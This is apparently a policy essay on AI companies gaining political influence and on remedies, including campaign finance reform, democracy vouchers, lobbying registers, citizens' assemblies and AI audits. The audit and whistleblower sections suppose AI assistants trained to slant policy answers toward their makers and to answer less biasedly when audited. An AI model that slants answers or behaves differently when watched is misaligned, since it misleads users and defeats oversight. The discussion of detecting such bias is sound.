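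Governments have strong powers over AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's models offline. Officials can also fine a company, prosecute its managers and send police to its data centres. As long as AI companies need buildings, electricity and staff inside a country, they can't easily escape its courts.

### Could workers and taxpayers lose their leverage?

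Citizens have some power over governments besides their votes, because they can strike and governments depend on their taxes. Hadshar fears that people who live on state handouts would have much less to bargain with, even if the handouts were generous.

Workers still had this leverage when the first AI chatbots arrived. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. According to Dorrell in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. In both cases, the employers still needed the striking workers.

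Hadshar compares the loss of taxpayers' leverage to the "resource curse", in which a government funded by oil has less reason to listen to its people. By her rough figures, oil provides 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is a healthy democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found oil or because it depends less on oil.

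Dorrell's tax figures give an idea of how far the United States is from this. Taxes on employment made up about 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024, and 46 percent in Britain. If AI replaced American workers and the government recovered all the lost revenue by taxing AI companies, those companies would supply 30 percent of its revenue, as oil does in Norway, only after about 45 percent of employment taxes had disappeared. Even if all of those taxes disappeared, the companies would supply 67 percent, slightly less than oil does in the Gulf.

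This step probably needs something close to AGI, because AI would have to replace a very large share of paid work. A milder version could come sooner. Carvalho expects that a government losing income tax just as more people need welfare would have to make a deal with AI companies, which would then gain a say in what the government funds. A company that paid even 5 percent of a country's taxes could get a minister's attention by threatening to leave.

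Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, objected that retired and unemployed people can vote and governments broadly look after them. Hadshar agreed that values matter as well as economic power, but did not want to rely on values alone. Pensioners may do well partly because they live among workers who expect to retire one day. Nobody knows how a democracy would treat its citizens if hardly any of them worked.

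### Do laws come too late?

Optimists about AI companies often point to antitrust law, which governments can use to break up a company that has grown too powerful. A pessimist might reply that governments take about ten years to respond properly to a new technology. If AI companies could gain unprecedented power in two or three years, they might capture their regulators, or make them irrelevant, before anyone agreed on what to do.

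The ten-year figure is a guess, but Congress has been slow to pass a general AI law. That slowness doesn't depend on AGI, though faster progress in AI makes it more dangerous.

Presidents and ministers can move much faster, as they did with Anthropic. The export controls and the supply-chain designation both came from officials using existing powers, without a new vote in Congress. This speed makes it less likely that a company will become too powerful before the state can respond, but fast decisions also get less scrutiny.

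Barnett argues that governments should prepare early because they may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it. This is a stronger argument for measures that keep options open, such as tracking AI chips, than for detailed rules about how companies should build their products. Detailed rules written early may be wrong, and large companies may be better able to comply with them than small ones.

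### Rivals and hostile voters

The leading AI companies also work against each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have backed competing bills, and their leaders and investors have funded opposing super PACs. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its competitors got the work. If an AI company tried to defy the government, other AI companies would probably offer to help the government replace it.

This protection is weaker where the companies want the same thing. They may all prefer low taxes on AI and cheap electricity for data centres, even if they disagree about liability for disasters. The protection would also weaken if one company pulled far ahead. Hadshar expects significant gaps between companies' AI systems even if AI doesn't rapidly improve itself, though the gaps could be much larger if it does.

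Public hostility makes politicians harder to influence with money. In Dal Bó's model, angry constituents could raise the price of bribing a subcommittee from three cents to $800,000. An AI company could easily afford that, but paying it would be a crime. Legal advertising may not save a senator's seat if voters in her state are angry about data centres.

AI companies could try to make the public less hostile to them. Barnett cites a report that one company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. If that is accurate, it is a crude example of what better AI could do more convincingly.

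Public hostility does little to stop small favours that voters never hear about. It would do more to stop a company from openly refusing to obey a law, because everyone would hear about it. Before AGI, an AI company therefore seems much more likely to capture particular agencies and committees than to become impossible to govern.

### What if the government captures the companies?

AGI could also make the state too powerful. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows the idea that free countries live in a "narrow corridor" between an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern, and a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for its citizens to control. AGI could give companies and other private groups enough power to overwhelm the state, or give the state the power to watch everyone and punish every small offence.

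Bullock and colleagues consider AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. That is a lower threshold than being able to do all paid work, so some of these effects could arrive well before most people lose their jobs.

Anthropic's request for a rehearing raises an existing version of this problem. The company argues that the September ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's side, since Americans elect the president who commands the military, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers to decide what the military may do.

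That argument justifies buying from another supplier, but it is a much weaker justification for punishing a company for criticising the government, which Lin found had happened. If officials can punish one company for refusing a demand, other companies have good reason to agree to the next demand, even if it has little to do with defence.

Hadshar describes one possible outcome, in which a head of state has the AI systems used by the government and the army trained to be loyal to him personally. If he later tried to cancel an election, those systems would already have replaced many of the officials who might have refused to help.

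Companies and the state could also merge without either trying to capture the other. Carvalho expects governments that fear losing to China to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, help finance them, protect their secrets and choose which of them succeed. Eventually it might be hard to tell the government from the industry. Carvalho sees an early sign of this in Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025.

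Outsiders would struggle to tell who was in charge of such a partnership. The technology companies that gave to President Trump's projects, for example, may have wanted to buy favours or to stay out of trouble. Voters could be worse off under a partnership than if either side had captured the other, because companies and officials who share interests have little reason to expose each other.

### What would count as evidence?

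The signs in the table would be better evidence that a company has escaped government control than large revenues, a large lobbying budget or a single friendly policy, none of which is enough to show it.

| What to watch | Sign that companies are escaping control | Sign that governments still have it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a supplier | An agency gives up because no rival can do the work | Agencies can switch within months |
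| Fines and court orders | A company ignores them and officials do nothing | Companies pay, comply or appeal |
| Safety tests | Officials have to rely on the company's own results | Government staff find faults that the company missed |
| Tax revenue | AI companies supply around 30 percent | Employment taxes still supply most of it |
| Well-known disputes | Companies win against both public opinion and rival companies | Companies win mainly on details that few people notice |

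The public evidence from 2026 mostly fits the right-hand column. The Pentagon replaced Claude, Anthropic challenged the decision in court, and the industry failed to get Congress to override state AI laws. But several companies had models of similar quality at the time, so these events are weak evidence of what would happen if only one company could do the work.

The clearest sign that a company had become too powerful to govern would be an official who had the legal power to act against it and wanted to, but held back because the government could not manage without the company's systems. Nobody would announce such a decision, and it might look like ordinary caution from outside. Researchers could ask officials about it in confidential interviews. An agency could also test its dependence on a supplier by switching off that supplier's AI for a week and recording what work stopped.

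## What would make capture harder?

Governments can still make AI companies obey the law, so they could also set stricter rules for how companies seek influence. Cities, states and other countries have tried many of the possible remedies, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers know more about how these reforms affect elections than how they affect policy.

### Showing who lobbies and who pays

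Voters can't punish a senator for a favour they never hear about. Public registers help journalists and rivals find such favours, but the American and European ones record different things.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | People who spend at least 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying, through their employers | Any organisation that wants meetings with senior officials or passes to Parliament |
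| Spending | Every quarter, to the nearest $10,000 | Once a year, within a broad range |
| Contacts | The chamber or agency, but not the official | Commissioners, senior Commission staff and MEPs publish their own meetings |
| Penalty | Fines of up to $200,000, and prison for corrupt violations | Removal from the register |

If the chemical maker lobbied against the groundwater clause, the American register would show roughly what it spent on lobbying that quarter and that it contacted the Senate, but not which senators. The Brussels records would show which officials the company met, but only a rough annual total for its lobbying on all subjects. A register with both kinds of information would be better than either. But officials list only what they regard as a meeting, so an MEP who watched football from Huawei's box might leave the occasion out.

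Donors can hide more easily. Suppose the chemical maker's owner sets up Clear Creek LLC on Monday, puts $2 million into it, and has it give the money to a super PAC on Friday. The super PAC truthfully reports that its donor is Clear Creek LLC, which has no staff, website or history. In 2011 a company called W Spann LLC gave $1 million to a super PAC supporting Mitt Romney and closed down less than three months later. Edward Conard, a former colleague of Romney's, admitted he was behind it only after journalists reported the gift.

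US federal law bans political donations in someone else's name, but when a company donates, the Federal Election Commission has to show that it was a front for someone else. In May 2025 the commission lost the quorum it needs to penalise anyone. A 2021 law would have made most small companies tell the Treasury who owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies.

Arizona's voters approved a better rule in 2022, with 72 percent in favour. It requires groups that spend heavily on campaign advertising to trace any donation above $5,000 to its original source, however many companies it has passed through.

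Disclosure can expose donors to retaliation. In 1958 the Supreme Court let the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, keep its members' names from Alabama's officials, who might have helped to persecute them. A high disclosure threshold deals with most of this problem, because few people who need protection give $5,000 to a political group. Disclosure has also proved useful against AI super PACs. Sledge used FEC records to trace their spending, and candidates could attack opponents for taking their help only because the spending was public.

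### Limiting the money

American courts leave little room for limits on campaign spending. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *NRSC v. FEC* against limits on how much parties can spend in coordination with candidates, overruling a 2001 decision. The vote was six to three, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the opinion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court opens floodgates to more coordinated campaign spending*.

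*NRSC v. FEC* (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the sums involved. A person may give up to $3,500 per election to a federal candidate, but up to $44,300 a year to a national party committee. Suppose 100 of the chemical maker's executives and investors each give a committee the maximum, or $4.43 million in total. Before the ruling, the party could spend only $65,300 per candidate in coordination with most of its House candidates. Now it could spend the whole $4.43 million in coordination with one of them.

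The Court thought other rules would prevent abuse. The FEC explains that gifts to a party earmarked for a candidate legally count as gifts to that candidate, and that the party must disclose its donors. But the 100 donors wouldn't need to earmark anything if the party already knew whom they wanted to help. Companies still can't give to national parties, and super PACs still can't coordinate with candidates, so Hong and colleagues expect super PACs to stay popular.

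Some states are testing ways around *Citizens United*. In November 2026, Montana's voters approved Initiative 194 by 65 percent to 34 (Mabie, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). Unless a court intervenes, the initiative bans corporations from spending money on the state's elections starting January 1, 2027. The ban also covers unions and nonprofits, including dark money groups, according to TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026).

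The initiative's supporters argue that corporations have only the powers that states choose to give them. Tom Moore, whose paper helped to inspire the initiative, told Montana Free Press that no ruling has ever required a state to give corporations the power to spend on politics. Opponents have sued, and critics quoted in *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (Osmonbekov, 2026) doubt that the Supreme Court will accept the theory. Their doubts are reasonable because the Court struck down an older Montana ban on corporate spending in 2012, and it often stops states from making people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. Even if the ban survives, billionaires could still buy political advertisements with their own money.

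Michigan voters approved a narrower measure, which limits political spending by utilities and large government contractors (Michigan Public, *Proposal 2 for 'money out of politics' passes in Michigan*, 2026). According to House's *Michigan elections* (2026), it covers monopoly electricity companies, companies with more than $250,000 in state contracts, and people closely connected to them. It would probably cover an AI company with state contracts above that amount.

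Business groups told voters that the measure violated free speech and favoured unions and out-of-state donors. But a company whose prices or contracts depend on the state has an obvious reason to trade money for official action, and such trades are the only kind of corruption the Supreme Court lets governments target. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld the national ban on contractors' contributions in 2015. The part of the measure about connected people will probably be harder to defend.

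Other democracies limit campaign spending itself. The political scientist Alexander Fouirnaies studied British parliamentary elections from 1885 to 2019. He found that when the government let candidates spend more, fewer people ran, races became less competitive and incumbents gained a bigger advantage. His study can't show whether companies also got more favours. Britain still lets companies make very large donations to parties.

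Caps on campaign spending also need enforcement. Nicolas Sarkozy's 2012 campaign for the French presidency spent almost twice the legal limit and hid the excess with false invoices. He lost the election, and French courts took until 2025 to settle the case against him.

### Giving voters money to give away

If candidates depend on a small group of donors, one remedy is to give everyone else vouchers to donate. People who gave $200 or less supplied less than a quarter of campaign money in the 2020 election, according to Henderson and Han's *If We Build It, Only Some Will Come*. In each regular election cycle since 2017, Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers that they can give to candidates for city office. Candidates qualify by collecting signatures and small donations and accepting limits on what they raise.

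The economists Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle's council races in 2017 and 2019 with earlier ones and with races in other cities in Washington and California. The University of Washington's *Seattle democracy vouchers increase donations, number of candidates in city elections* (2022) reports their results.

| For each race | Estimated effect of vouchers |
|---|---|
| Total donations | Up 53% |
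| Number of donors | Up 350% |
| Money from donations under $200 | Up about 270% |
| Number of candidates | Up 86% |

Incumbents also won much less often. Griffith and Noonen's draft paper, *Does Public Campaign Funding Crowd Out Private Donation Activity?*, put the increase in total donations at 62 to 100 percent, so the size of that increase is uncertain. Voucher candidates in the 2017 general election raised 93 percent of their funds from city residents, compared with 76 percent for all candidates for the same seats in 2015, according to the Brennan Center's *Voucher-Funded Seattle Candidates Relied More on Constituents than on Non-Constituent Donors*.

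Most Seattle residents don't use their democracy vouchers. In 2025 the city mailed about 517,000 packets, and 45,773 residents used them, according to the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report*. Candidates received $3.7 million, and running the programme cost another $1.9 million, or 52 cents for each dollar they received. Cohen (2025) reported that opponents said participation was too low to justify a tax that raises $4.5 million a year, though the tax comes to only about $13 a year on a $900,000 home.

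Low participation is a weaker objection than it sounds, because even 9 percent of the city is a far larger group for candidates to depend on than the little more than 2,000 donors that council races averaged in 2015. Voters renewed the programme in August 2025 with 59 percent of the vote, according to KNKX's *What happens to money set aside for unused Democracy Vouchers?* (2025), and every winner that November had taken part in it.

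Outside spending is a bigger problem. Candidates for district council seats could raise only $187,500, according to Axios' *How Seattle's democracy vouchers are working* (2023). The city can lift that cap when opponents and PACs spend more, but perhaps too late to help. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business PAC in Seattle, but most of the PAC's candidates lost. Matching outside spending would be harder in a congressional race. For Alex Bores to match the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against him in New York, 81,000 people would have to give him all four of their vouchers.

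Governments can't easily fix this by giving candidates more public money when their opponents spend more. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down an Arizona scheme that did so, according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026).

### Making officials wait

An official who hopes to work for the chemical maker may treat it leniently. A waiting period before she can lobby her old colleagues makes her less valuable to the company. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members must wait one.

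In the study of lobbyists whose old bosses left the Senate, clients paid less as soon as the connection was gone, which suggests that a waiting period could work. But connections can outlast a short wait. If a quarter of an official's contacts leave their posts each year, she will still have 56 percent of them after two years, and it will take five years for the share to fall below 25 percent.

A former legislator can advise lobbyists without contacting officials herself. Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, left the Senate in 2005 and advised clients on policy for more than a decade before he registered as a lobbyist in 2016. A ban that covered paid advice on lobbying would close much of this gap.

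Long bans on working for industry after leaving government could discourage good people from taking government jobs. This would be a serious problem for AI agencies, because many people who understand advanced models will want to return to the companies that build them. A government could pay former officials during the ban, or bar them only from joining companies whose cases they handled.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

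A company can spend years getting to know a legislator, but it can't know in advance who will sit in a citizens' assembly, a group of people selected at random to study a question for weeks or months and recommend an answer. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 ordinary members and a judge in the chair. In a country of four million adults, each person has about a one in 40,000 chance of joining an assembly of that size, so a company would have to befriend about 40,000 people beforehand to expect one friend among the members. The members also have no campaigns for a company to fund.

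Members are easier to influence once they have taken their seats. A company could offer a member a job, and she wouldn't have to worry that accepting it would hurt her chances of re-election. More often, it would probably try to influence what the members hear. The organisers choose the question, the witnesses and the briefing papers, and a company that funds much of the research on a subject could affect the evidence without meeting any members. Opposing groups should therefore share control over the choice of witnesses.

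The lottery itself can go wrong. In 2018 Ireland's organisers dropped seven new members after learning that a polling company's recruiter had found them through personal contacts.

Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for decades, and 66 percent of voters agreed in 2018. But few companies had much at stake. France's climate convention of 2019 and 2020 was a harder test, because many of the 149 proposals made by its 150 members would have cost industries money. The government and parliament weakened or dropped a large number of the proposals.

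Members of a citizens' assembly aren't elected, so it makes sense for elected politicians or voters to make the final decision. But that gives lobbyists a second chance to influence the outcome.

### Technical staff for governments

Legislators without their own experts have to rely on companies for facts. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it. In 2023 Britain set up an institute to test advanced AI models, and the US Commerce Department has a similar centre.

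Hiring 150 AI specialists for Congress at $300,000 each would cost $45 million a year, less than 1 percent of the federal lobbying spending recorded in 2025. Poorly funded state legislatures copy more from lobbyists' model bills, which is indirect evidence that staff matter.

AI companies can pay specialists far more than governments do, so private foundations have paid for some AI experts to work in congressional offices. But foundations have their own views on AI policy, and specialists who come from AI companies may keep those companies' views. Congress would do better to pay the salaries itself and to hire from universities and other industries as well as from AI companies.

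### Checking bills for hidden beneficiaries

Spotting the favour hidden in the words "in any one tank" requires data about companies' tanks. American companies already have to tell state and local officials about many of the hazardous chemicals they store. A public AI tool could compare each new definition in a bill with these records and list the plants it would exempt. If one company owned 17 of the 20 plants on the list, a reporter would have reason to question that company about the definition.

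Parts of such a tool exist. The news organisation CalMatters runs Digital Democracy, a public site that uses AI to transcribe hearings in California's legislature and links them to votes and donations. Working out who gains from a changed definition would be a further step.

Almost every clause helps somebody, so the tool would raise many false alarms. If it flagged 50 clauses in a long bill and only one hid a favour, a few people could check them all in a couple of days. House rules give members 72 hours to read a bill, but the House often waives this requirement, which can leave too little time for those checks. A waiting rule that leaders couldn't waive so easily might therefore help as much as the software.

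A company could also run its own amendments through the tool until one triggered no warning. Officials could make this harder by giving the tool confidential records, such as the tax data of the company's rivals, and publishing only the warnings.

### Real people without real names

Checking the identity of everyone who comments on a rule would stop most forgery, but it could also expose a worker who complained about her employer. An agency could use cryptography to avoid exposing her. An office that issues driving licences could check once that she is a real person and put a digital credential on her phone. When she comments on a rule, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential and produces a code, which is the same each time she comments on that rule but different for every other rule. The agency can therefore count her once without learning who she is or connecting her comments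 on different rules.

EU governments have until the end of 2026 to offer their citizens digital identity wallets, which could in principle hold credentials like this.

People could rent out their credentials, but that would cost a company much more than forgery does. The broadband industry's campaign against net neutrality paid about 49 cents for each fake comment. If people charged $5 each, 8.5 million comments would cost $42.5 million, about ten times as much. Some people have no smartphone or official identification, so agencies should still read unverified comments for their arguments, even if they don't count them as evidence of public support.

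### Auditing AI assistants

An outside auditor could check whether AI assistants' answers about AI policy lean towards their makers' interests. The auditor would need roughly 10,000 answers from each assistant to tell one that favours a bill in 52 percent of its answers from one that favours it in 50 percent. Software could collect these at little cost. A company might make its assistant give less biased answers to an auditor, so the auditor should also collect answers that ordinary users have volunteered.

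Governments could misuse such audits. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that were politically neutral, and his main example of bias was diversity policy. Officials who can decide what counts as neutral can use that power to punish companies they dislike. Audits would be safer if independent auditors ran them, published their questions and results, and couldn't impose penalties.

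### Protecting employees who speak up

The people who trained a slanted assistant would know about the slant even if an audit missed it, but employees have had reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees could lose their shares in the company for criticising it.

Since January 2026, California has barred large AI developers from punishing safety employees who report catastrophic dangers, and has required these companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to begin in August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover AI workers throughout the United States, but the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

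California's law would do little against political influence. An employee who reported that her company had trained its assistant to argue against a state bill might have no protection, because the slant could be legal and would not cause a catastrophe. Legislators could extend protection to anyone who reports a secret attempt to influence legislation through a product.

Companies reasonably worry about trade secrets and false accusations. The law could require employees to go to a regulator first and let them go public if the regulator does nothing within a few months, as EU law does in many cases.

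### Buying from more than one company

An agency that would have to spend $40 million to replace its only AI supplier is in a weak position to regulate that supplier. Suppose it gave a fifth of the work to a second company and kept its data in a form that both could use. If switching then cost $5 million, the first supplier would have far less power over it.

The Pentagon has done something like this with cloud computing. In 2021 it cancelled a contract with Microsoft worth up to $10 billion, and the next year it split a new one among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In April 2025 the White House issued guidance that agencies should avoid becoming locked in to one AI supplier.

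Running two systems costs more and gives staff more to learn, so it makes most sense for work that an agency can't stop. It also won't help much if all the suppliers want the same policy.

### Why would legislators vote for reform?

Incumbents won under the existing rules and have good reason to keep them. The Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Biennial Report of Election Financing* describes officeholders' hold on their jobs as "tenuous" after ten years of vouchers. Few legislators would welcome that result, even though many voters would.

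Voters can sometimes pass reforms themselves, as they did in Montana, Michigan, Arizona and Seattle, but only about half the states allow this, and the federal government doesn't. Voters also reject some reforms, such as California's Proposition 4, which the legislature put on the November 2026 ballot to allow more public funding of campaigns (LAist, *Prop 4 fails, ending latest effort to allow taxpayer funding*, 2026). Opponents had argued that there was little evidence public money would bring in more candidates, Yu reported in *Will California's Prop. 4 curb the influence of money in politics?* (2026). Seattle's results suggest otherwise, though they come from one city.

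Scandals can persuade legislators to act against their own interests. Congress limited campaign contributions in 1974, after Watergate. In 2007, after the lobbyist Jack Abramoff admitted bribing officials, it doubled the time senators must wait after leaving office before they can lobby Congress. In 2023 the European Parliament required all its members to publish their meetings with lobbyists, after police investigating bribes from Qatar found large amounts of cash.

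A later start date also helps a reform. In May 2026, Hawaii's governor signed a law much like Montana's, but it doesn't take effect until July 2027 (Kelleher, 2026, *New Hawaii law targets corporate influence in politics after Citizens United ruling*). The legislators who voted for it could therefore run once more under the old rules. Opponents sued in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hawaii Corporate Political Donation Ban Draws Challenge* (2026).

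Legislators may also support reform because it is popular. Michigan's House passed the limits on utilities and contractors by a large margin in August 2026, before voters approved them (Jackson, 2026, *‘Michiganders for Money Out of Politics’ petition taken up in the House*). At least 100 members of the next Congress have promised to refuse money from corporate PACs, according to a campaign group that TriplePundit cites. They give up little by promising this, since super PACs can still spend on their behalf, but they may find it awkward to vote against reform.

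*A New Era of Reform* (Waldman, 2026) proposes a ban on political spending by contractors, public funding that favours small donors, and a constitutional amendment. Congress could pass the first two as ordinary laws. An amendment would normally need a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then ratification by 38 states.

Legislators could also let other people write the rules. In 2004 British Columbia asked an assembly of 160 citizens, selected mostly by lot, to design a new voting system. Nearly 58 percent of voters supported the assembly's proposal the next year, but it failed because the government had required 60 percent.
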